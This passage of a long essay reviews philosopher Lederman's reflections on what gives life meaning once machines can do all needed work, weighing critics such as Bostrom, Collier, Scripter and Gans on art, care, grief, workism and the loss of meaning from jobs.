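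Suits saw the difficulty himself. Near the end of his book, the Grasshopper has a vision of people in Utopia who decide that a life of only games is hardly worth living and persuade themselves that their houses and old scientific problems matter after all.

### Art and the making of a self

Lederman expects that no human would be among the great writers or sculptors of a post-instrumental world. He thinks everyone else would gain, since machines would make better art of almost any kind we now enjoy.

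A commenter called Matthijs thought art made by machines would be empty. He wants art to have taken effort and to come from someone he can relate to, as he does when he looks at a cave painting and imagines what people saw and felt thousands of years ago. Lederman answered that we sometimes admire art because it was effortless, and that if we could appreciate an alien's work, we could appreciate a machine's too. He allowed that the human body matters in dance and perhaps in calligraphy, but he bet that being made by a human accounts for only a small part of the value of most art. Matthijs admitted that he might come to appreciate a machine's art if he first had a meaningful relationship with the machine, and Lederman agreed to disagree.

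Neither Lederman's view nor Matthijs's gives the pessimist much support. If Lederman is right, audiences will get wonderful new art, though human artists will no longer be the best. If Matthijs is right, people will still want something that only other people can supply. Human artists could then meet that want, which may be a significant one, and needed work would not quite have ended.

Lederman also thinks machines can't take away one job, self-fashioning, which is the work of becoming a particular person with one's own kind of patience, humour, rage and taste. He regards this work as a kind of art. A machine might give someone very good advice about it, but couldn't do it for them.

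Polak objected that becoming yourself requires real challenges. Lederman replied that it depends what you count as real, since his climbing and the novels he reads are part of who he is. That seems right about hobbies and tastes, but less convincing about patience or generosity, which people mostly learn by dealing with others who need something from them. Lederman also worries elsewhere in the essay that we might lose our own style and voice when machines help with everything we write, so the work of becoming yourself may not be quite as safe as he says. But he claims only that it could give "some of us" something more to live for.

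### Love and care

Lederman describes an argument from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* that threatens even family life. Bostrom suggests that loving parents might give up raising their own children, because a robot could teach a child to read better than they could and would never lose its patience. By this reasoning, parents who sometimes snap at their child would be selfish to insist on doing the job themselves.

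Lederman calls this a hard question. He suggests that much care meets small needs, and that the value of helping each other might outweigh a robot's ability to do it better. He adds that even if Bostrom is right, we could still love each other without changing nappies.

Two commenters thought Lederman had said far too little about care. One of them, Sara, had worked in an old people's home while she was a physics student and believed that nothing beats a human touch. She said that even if patients with dementia couldn't tell the difference, she would feel it herself. Lederman asked her whether it would still matter that a human was doing the caring if machines were just as good at it and had real feelings. He shared her sense that it would, but found it surprisingly hard to say why.

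Sarah argued that, on Bostrom's reasoning, a parent with a mental illness or a physical disability ought to give her child to someone healthier. If we find that repugnant, she said, it is because the relationship between this parent and this child matters, not just how well the child turns out. She added that newborns know their mother's scent and will often settle only with her. Lederman replied that a future society might copy the scent. He would have found it "a great consolation" if mothers were irreplaceable, but he felt he was "grasping at straws".

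He gave up too easily here. Copying the scent wouldn't turn a machine into the person the child already knows and loves, so Sarah has a good reason not to replace a parent in an existing family. Her argument is weaker for children who haven't been born. A machine that raised a child from birth would have its own history with that child, and the child might love it.

Lederman told another reader that he was much less confident about family care than about work, and that losing this kind of relationship might "just be bad". This matters because love of family comes first on his list of goods that would make up for the loss of work. People would have less of this love, or at least fewer ways to show it, if Bostrom is right. But if Sara and Sarah are right, some needed work would always be left for us.

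### A life built on relationships

Clara Collier, in *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* (2026), expects that love and friendship will survive and that people will build their lives around them, and this frightens her. She looks at three groups who didn't get their sense of worth from work. The courtiers of Louis XIV lived in luxury and spent their days on gossip and precedence. One duke spent years on questions such as what hats magistrates could wear in front of dukes. The second group, rich women in an American city in the 1980s, sat on charity boards to raise money. About a third of them disliked it, and one said she was satisfied by "that illusion of being useful". The third was the Italian-American community of Boston's West End in the 1950s, where people had jobs but cared much more about their relatives and old friends. The community was warm, but boys there could be bullied for doing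 too well at school.

Collier thinks these worlds were narrow for the same reason. When people get their dignity from belonging to a group, they put great effort into defending their place in it and keeping the others in line. A job lets a person earn respect from strangers instead. Collier and her fellow editors at Asterisk write in *All Work and No Play* (2026) that we are lucky to be able to meet this need through "cold, impersonal paid employment".

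None of Collier's groups lived in a post-instrumental world. The courtiers were competing for land and posts, and the West Enders were poor and had good reason to stick together. With plenty for everyone, people might be more relaxed about who belongs, although status would still be limited. Lederman could also reply that he was writing about love, not rank. But the same family and friends would have to provide both, and Collier gives good reasons to think this could strain the love. Her charity fundraiser also suggests that people with everything they need may still want to be useful, and may settle for pretending that they are.

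### The oversized gourd

The *Zhuangzi*, an ancient Daoist classic from China, has a more cheerful view of being useless. The published essay does not mention it, but when a commenter called A. Karhukainen recommended it as an antidote to the hype, Lederman replied that he had discussed it at one point. He joked that we should all be "floating down rivers in oversized gourds" and enjoying our uselessness.

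In the story, the king of Wei gives the philosopher Huizi some seeds, and Huizi grows an enormous gourd. It is too heavy to lift when full of water, and ladles cut from it are too big to dip into anything, so he decides it is useless and smashes it. His friend Zhuangzi tells him he is bad at using big things, and asks why he didn't make it into a float and go drifting on the rivers and lakes.

This suits Lederman's purpose quite well, since drifting on a lake is clearly an artificial project. But the gourd has a use after all, one that Huizi had failed to imagine. The next story is closer to the case of people whom nobody needs. Huizi complains about a tree so twisted that no carpenter will look at it, and Zhuangzi suggests that he nap under it. Nobody will ever cut the tree down, because its wood is useless.

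The tree is safe because it doesn't depend on the carpenters, whereas people in a post-instrumental world would depend on the machines for everything, and therefore on whoever controlled the machines. Leiter and Mateus Araújo both worried about this.

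## Why Lederman still grieves, and whether the loss can be made good

Lederman rejects the hardline pessimists' view but still has fits of dread. He expects them to continue, and he spends much of the essay trying to make sense of them. He began looking for comparisons in the summer of 2023, while staying with his wife's parents in Val Camonica, a valley in the Italian Alps.

### Shanks, handwriting and chestnuts

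Lederman thought of William Shanks, a British mathematician who calculated π by hand to 707 digits in 1873. Shanks made a mistake at digit 527, so almost 200 of the digits were wrong. He later spent years on a table of the reciprocals of the primes up to 110,000, calculating in the morning and checking in the afternoon. By the 1940s a machine could have made the table in a day. Shanks's story shows how a machine can make someone's life's work look like a waste of time. Lederman is sad about Shanks, but he doesn't grieve for hand calculation, and it is hard to imagine anyone wanting to go back to spending their mornings on it.

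Handwriting seemed a closer comparison, because it was once part of a person's style, and something personal was lost when people switched to typewriters. Lederman moves on without explaining what this comparison lacks. Presumably handwriting is too small a part of life, since people who stopped writing by hand kept their jobs, neighbours and most of their habits.

His favorite comparison comes from the valley around him, where the villages have their own dialects, which the young no longer speak. Chestnuts were once so important there that people in Paspardo call one chestnut-lined street "bread street". Chestnut porridge is *skelt* in Sellero, where his in-laws live, but *pult* in Paspardo. Boiled chestnuts are *tetighe*, and dried ones are *biline* or *bascocc*, which become *broalade* when seasoned and boiled. Every hundred yards of the walk from Sellero to the summer pastures has its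 own name, but people now drive up too fast to use the names, and some buy their chestnuts in a shop.

Lederman thinks people can reasonably grieve for all this even though life in the valley has improved. The old people don't want to go back fifty years, when it was harder to be sure of a meal. He expects to feel much the same about "the work that once was part of who we were".

Lederman can consistently grieve for what is lost and think the result better on balance, because grief is about one thing that has gone, while the overall judgment is about everything together. Parents can miss having small children and still be glad that they grew up. But grief is reasonable only if the thing was worth having. Lederman holds that service is good in itself, so he has something to grieve for when it ends, but he denies that being first to a discovery is good in itself, which makes it harder to see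 why a philosopher or mathematician should grieve for that. His best answer is that the work was part of who they were. If you have built your life around something, losing it may be worth grieving for even if you were wrong to value it so highly.

The valley's loss is gentler than the one Lederman fears. Its young people often left by choice, for better lives, and the old people who are losing the dialect also gained a reliable food supply. A worker replaced by a machine may have no choice and may see little of the benefit. People could also revive a dialect, since anyone who learns it from a grandparent really speaks it, but enthusiasm alone couldn't make work needed again in a post-instrumental world.

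### The job, the culture and the joint effort

Lederman's own most obvious loss would be his job. He says that if philosophy had an automated champion, he would feel, "right or wrong", as Lee Sedol did about Go. He is modest about what the world would lose, placing his own research in "a little backwater of human thought".

He worries more about the culture that made the job matter to him. Professional Americans of his time, he writes, have made work a central part of who they are, an attitude known as workism. Workists know where they belong by their degrees and jobs, as others do by their mountains and trees, so unemployment would take away "a central way we have of making sense of our lives". His parents hoped he would become a doctor or a lawyer and talked about contributing to society. He doubts that he or they would know how to be proud of a life devoted to family, art and games, however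 good it was.

Lederman compares himself to Newland Archer in Edith Wharton's novel *The Age of Innocence*. Archer gave up Ellen Olenska, the love of his life, and thirty years later his son Dallas arranges for them to meet. Archer wonders whether young people, who are so sure of getting what they want, can love as he did. Then he decides not to go up and see her, and tells his baffled son to say that he is old-fashioned. The comparison is apt because by then only the person Archer has become keeps him from Ellen. Lederman fears the next generation will look at him as Dallas looks at Archer.

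Lederman also expects to feel some bitterness. People born in Sellero in 1910 washed their clothes at the public fountains and lived to see their grandchildren use washing machines. They missed the gossip at the fountains, and they resented the young a little for not knowing how easy they had it. Lederman expects to feel a similar resentment about diseases that will kill people he loves but that his grandchildren will know how to cure. People in Sellero had a lifetime to get used to such changes, but Amodei has suggested that AI could fit a century of progress into a decade or less.

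But he says "the core of my dread is not about aging out of work". He feels closest to Hofstadter, who fears that even a gentle superintelligence would be "as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches". Today Lederman feels part of the advance of knowledge, the making of art and the effort to improve the world. He can't follow everything the best people do, but he understands enough to feel he belongs. He thinks he would understand too little of the machines' work to feel part of it.

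Lederman's case against the pessimists hardly addresses this fear. Straight after describing it, he returns to the value of work, which he says is far from the most important value in our lives. That most jobs are bad is no reason to give up a shared project that you love. It isn't narcissistic to want a part in such a project either, since people can work together on mathematics without anyone having to suffer. His remaining argument is that greater goods would make up for the loss. Perhaps they would, but one of his consolations was that people could still understand what the machines discover, and they couldn't if Hofstadter is right.

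The evidence from mathematics in 2026 is mixed. People quickly explained the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture but not that of the Riemann hypothesis. If machines can help people understand the machines' results, making sense of those results could also become a joint human effort.

A commenter called JimV suggested that people could also stay part of the story by crediting whatever AI achieves to the human race that made it. Lederman replied that people feel close to the achievements of their children and students, but much less so to those of their students' students' students. He feared that our connection to the machines' achievements might be that distant. When bagel wrote that most people are content with "moving the ball forward" and don't need to be great, Lederman broadly agreed, but added that AI could threaten small contributions too.

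### Age and retirement

Alex K, the commenter whose father had been pushed into retirement, explained the dread in a more ordinary way. He thought worries about AI were in many ways like worries about ageing, and suggested that a world of "lying flat" would be "a forced, early retirement". He said most people he had talked to would love to retire early. He called himself a weirdo for being so attached to work, and suspected that Lederman might be one too.

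Lederman loved these remarks. He said he had taken a lot of inspiration from *Midlife*, by the philosopher Kieran Setiya, and that the essay had at times included material about his age, 39. He had wanted readers to be able to conclude "that person is a bit of a nut", and he wasn't sure they would be wrong. He agreed that the feeling might just belong to a time of life.

Retirement is in one way harder than the post-instrumental world Lederman imagines, because retired people watch others carry on without them, while in that world nobody would be needed. But it is easier in another way, because a retired engineer can leave the next bridge to younger engineers, whereas Lederman fears the end of the whole profession.

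Lederman told a reader called RB that the essay was "a kind of therapy", meant to show both that worries about meaning are overblown and how the feeling of loss might still make sense. He has modest hopes for this therapy, since he writes in the essay that argument is "weak against the habits of years".

### Why other sources of meaning may not help

Lucas Scripter, a philosopher in Hong Kong, writes about those habits in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (2026). He argues that a person's history can make the loss of work, by which he means paid employment, very hard to repair. His concern is the period before a post-instrumental world, when machines have taken many people's jobs but plenty of others still have theirs.

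Scripter opposes two common reasons for not worrying about the loss of jobs. The "Other Sources of Meaning Objection" is that people without jobs can find meaning in families, hobbies, clubs and civic life. Mark Coeckelbergh, who takes this view, points out that more smoking and obesity would create jobs, but nobody wants more of either for that reason. The "Better Sources of Meaning Objection" is that these activities are also better sources of meaning than jobs, because they avoid the hierarchy and lack of freedom that Danaher thinks are built into employment.

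Scripter grants the economist Daniel Susskind's point that work matters so much to us only because of how our society is arranged. People who grew up in a world without jobs might well find meaning elsewhere, but that doesn't help people who grew up with them.

He calls meaning "embedded" because the value of an activity to someone depends on the society around them. Where people admire careers, those who lose their jobs may come to see themselves as losers. They also lose a practical way of doing good, since staff at a hospital or a company can do things they couldn't do alone. Scripter cites the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton, who studied "deaths of despair" in the United States and argued that working-class life could not survive without the jobs it was built on.

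Meaning is also "thick", in his terms, when it comes from commitments, projects and an identity that a person has built up over years. Scripter draws on Bernard Williams's idea of a "ground project", which is closely tied to a person's existence and helps give their life meaning. He also uses Christine Korsgaard's idea of a "practical identity", a description under which people value themselves. People can't simply decide to have a new ground project or practical identity.

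His example is long-haul trucking. Suppose self-driving trucks replaced the drivers almost overnight. Some drivers might not mind much, but others see being a trucker and living on the road as part of who they are. The world would no longer have a place for them. Scripter calls the sudden loss of a source of meaning a "meaning whack" and the disappearance of a whole kind of source a "meaning wipe". The truckers would suffer both, because they would have no time to adapt and no similar job to move to.

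There might be plenty of other good things to do, but Scripter argues that a particular person may be unable to take them up. He calls this the "accessibility problem". A designer who has lost her job may not have the training to find much consolation in playing music. Archer has the same trouble when he can't bring himself to go up and see Ellen. A basic income, which Scripter suspects will be necessary, would help the designer pay her rent but would not give her back the life she had built.

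This is persuasive about people who identify with their jobs, but it doesn't apply to Luo Huazhang, who was glad to leave his factory. Scripter's conclusion is also weaker than his opening summary, where he writes that some losses "cannot be made up". In the paper he allows that people can form new identities, sometimes quite suddenly, and concludes only that some lives will almost certainly suffer. He shows that recovery isn't guaranteed, but he has no data of his own on how many people recover.

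The threat may now reach more of the people he has in mind. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares how satisfying and meaningful various jobs are with how exposed they are to automation. The most automatable jobs tended to be the less satisfying ones according to estimates from 2013. This was no longer true of estimates from 2023, which took account of language models and included teachers, therapists and senior executives among the exposed. Exposed workers won't necessarily lose their jobs, since a machine may do only some of their tasks. But the finding weakens the comfort Lederman takes from most work being bad, because the good jobs may go as early as the bad ones.

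### Two meanings of "compensate"

Scripter quotes Lederman with approval on workism, grief and the speed of change. They agree that people formed by work may grieve for it, and that later generations who never knew it will have little to grieve for. By Lederman's account, those generations would still lack something good, the chance to be of service, but they probably wouldn't miss it.

Lederman and Scripter could both be right about whether anything can make up for the loss, even though they seem to disagree, because they mean different things by compensation. When Lederman says that love, art and other goods would "more than compensate", he is comparing two worlds, and one can be better on balance whoever gets the benefits. Scripter, who writes of a loss that "cannot be compensated for or offset elsewhere", is asking whether a particular trucker gets back as much as he has lost. If driverless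 trucks saved thousands of lives, they could make the world much better and still leave a 55-year-old driver with nothing to replace the life he had.

Lederman could accept this, since he doubts that he could adapt. He could also use Scripter's account to explain why his grief is reasonable. Scripter draws on the philosopher Michael Cholbi, who thinks we grieve for people in whom we have invested our identity, and that their deaths force us to rethink who we are. Scripter extends this idea to careers. On this view, a mathematician could reasonably grieve for a life of discovery whether or not being first was ever good in itself.

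This gives hardline pessimists little support, because the grief would fade as people who had never worked replaced those who had. But it does mean optimists can't console today's workers just by pointing out how happy their grandchildren will be.

### Losing the meaning before the job

Some of the loss may come while people are still employed. In *Replaceable but Employed*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) models workers who value both producing something useful and knowing that it depended on their own contribution. Suppose a translator learns that a machine could do her work just as well. Her translations are as useful as before, but she can no longer think that her readers depend on her for them. In the model, she can lose this even if her employer keeps her on.

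Gans finds that if wages adjust fully, employers have to pay people more to do work that now means less to them. If wages adjust only partly, workers bear some of the loss themselves. The loss can also make automation more likely. The developer of a machine may profit by demonstrating it in public before licensing it, because the demonstration makes human work less valuable and so can create demand for the machine. Gans calls this a "meaning externality" because the cost falls on people outside the deal. Unlike a better machine, publicity alone reduces the value of human work without improving the output.

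Higher pay may not compensate people like the workers in Jacobs's survey who would not give up their jobs for any income he offered.

An experiment gives the model some support. In *When AI Does the Work*, Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) showed public health slogans to 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands. They told some participants that an AI system had written the slogans and told others that a human professional had written the same slogans. Those who believed that AI had written them found the task modestly less meaningful and were 13% less likely to contribute a slogan of their own. But participants were judging a slogan rather than the career they had trained for. They were also told that AI had already done the work, whereas Gans is concerned with what happens when people learn that AI could do it.

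Lederman's fits of dread began in much this way. ChatGPT's release in 2022 was enough to start them, even though it could not replace a philosophy professor then. Yet he also writes that he knows how to "relish the twilight", and that the exploits around him seem "more poignant, and more beautiful, in the dusk". The thought that needed work may end has made it more precious to him. It is easier to feel this way while people still need the work. Gans describes what may happen once a machine can do it, and some of the young mathematicians who are losing their motivation may already have reached that point.
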